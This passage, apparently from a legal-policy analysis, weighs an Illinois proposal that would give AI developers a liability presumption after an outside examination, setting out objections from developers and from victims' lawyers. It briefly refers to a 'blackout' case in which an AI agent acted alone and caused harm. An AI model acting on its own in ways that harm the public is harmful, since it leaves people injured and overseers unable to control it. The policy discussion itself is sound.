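In the railway case, a competent outside examiner might well have tried splitting up the questions, and the company could have fixed the fault before release. If the examiner missed it too, the company would start the trial with the presumption. The families could still search its files and show that other developers were already running that test, and the jury would decide. If they found the engineer's memo, they could also seek punitive damages. The section would not apply to the blackout, where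 the agent acted alone.

Illinois would need someone to license the outside bodies. It could wait and accept those that California selects under SB 813, or it could ask SB 315's auditors to judge adequacy as well as compliance, though the auditors would then need more technical expertise.

Developers would object that this gives them little protection. They would pay for the examination, reveal their unredacted protocol and still go through discovery and a trial. Plaintiffs already have to prove carelessness, so the main benefits would be the rule against inference, the protection from punitive damages and whatever weight jurors gave to the presumption. Many companies might decline the offer, and the state would gain nothing from them. Developers would probably ask for a "clear and convincing" standard, which would make the presumption much more valuable but would also cause some families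 with good cases to lose. They could also fairly object to losing the presumption when the model acts alone, since the demanding examination they passed may have covered exactly that danger.

Victims' lawyers would object to the presumption because the developer would choose and pay the examiner, and jurors might treat the examiner's approval as an official verdict. The Consumer Attorneys' argument against SB 813 would apply again, since a company can already show a jury that it met a good outside standard. Paragraph 3 would also deprive plaintiffs of the inference Ramakrishnan recommends for obvious malfunctions. This would most hurt plaintiffs who could not afford technical experts. Weil would presumably dislike paragraph 4, because it restricts the punitive damages he wants courts to use more. Opponents of any shield could add that Illinois already has SB 315, which the legislature could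 amend to require the outside examination without giving developers any advantage in court.
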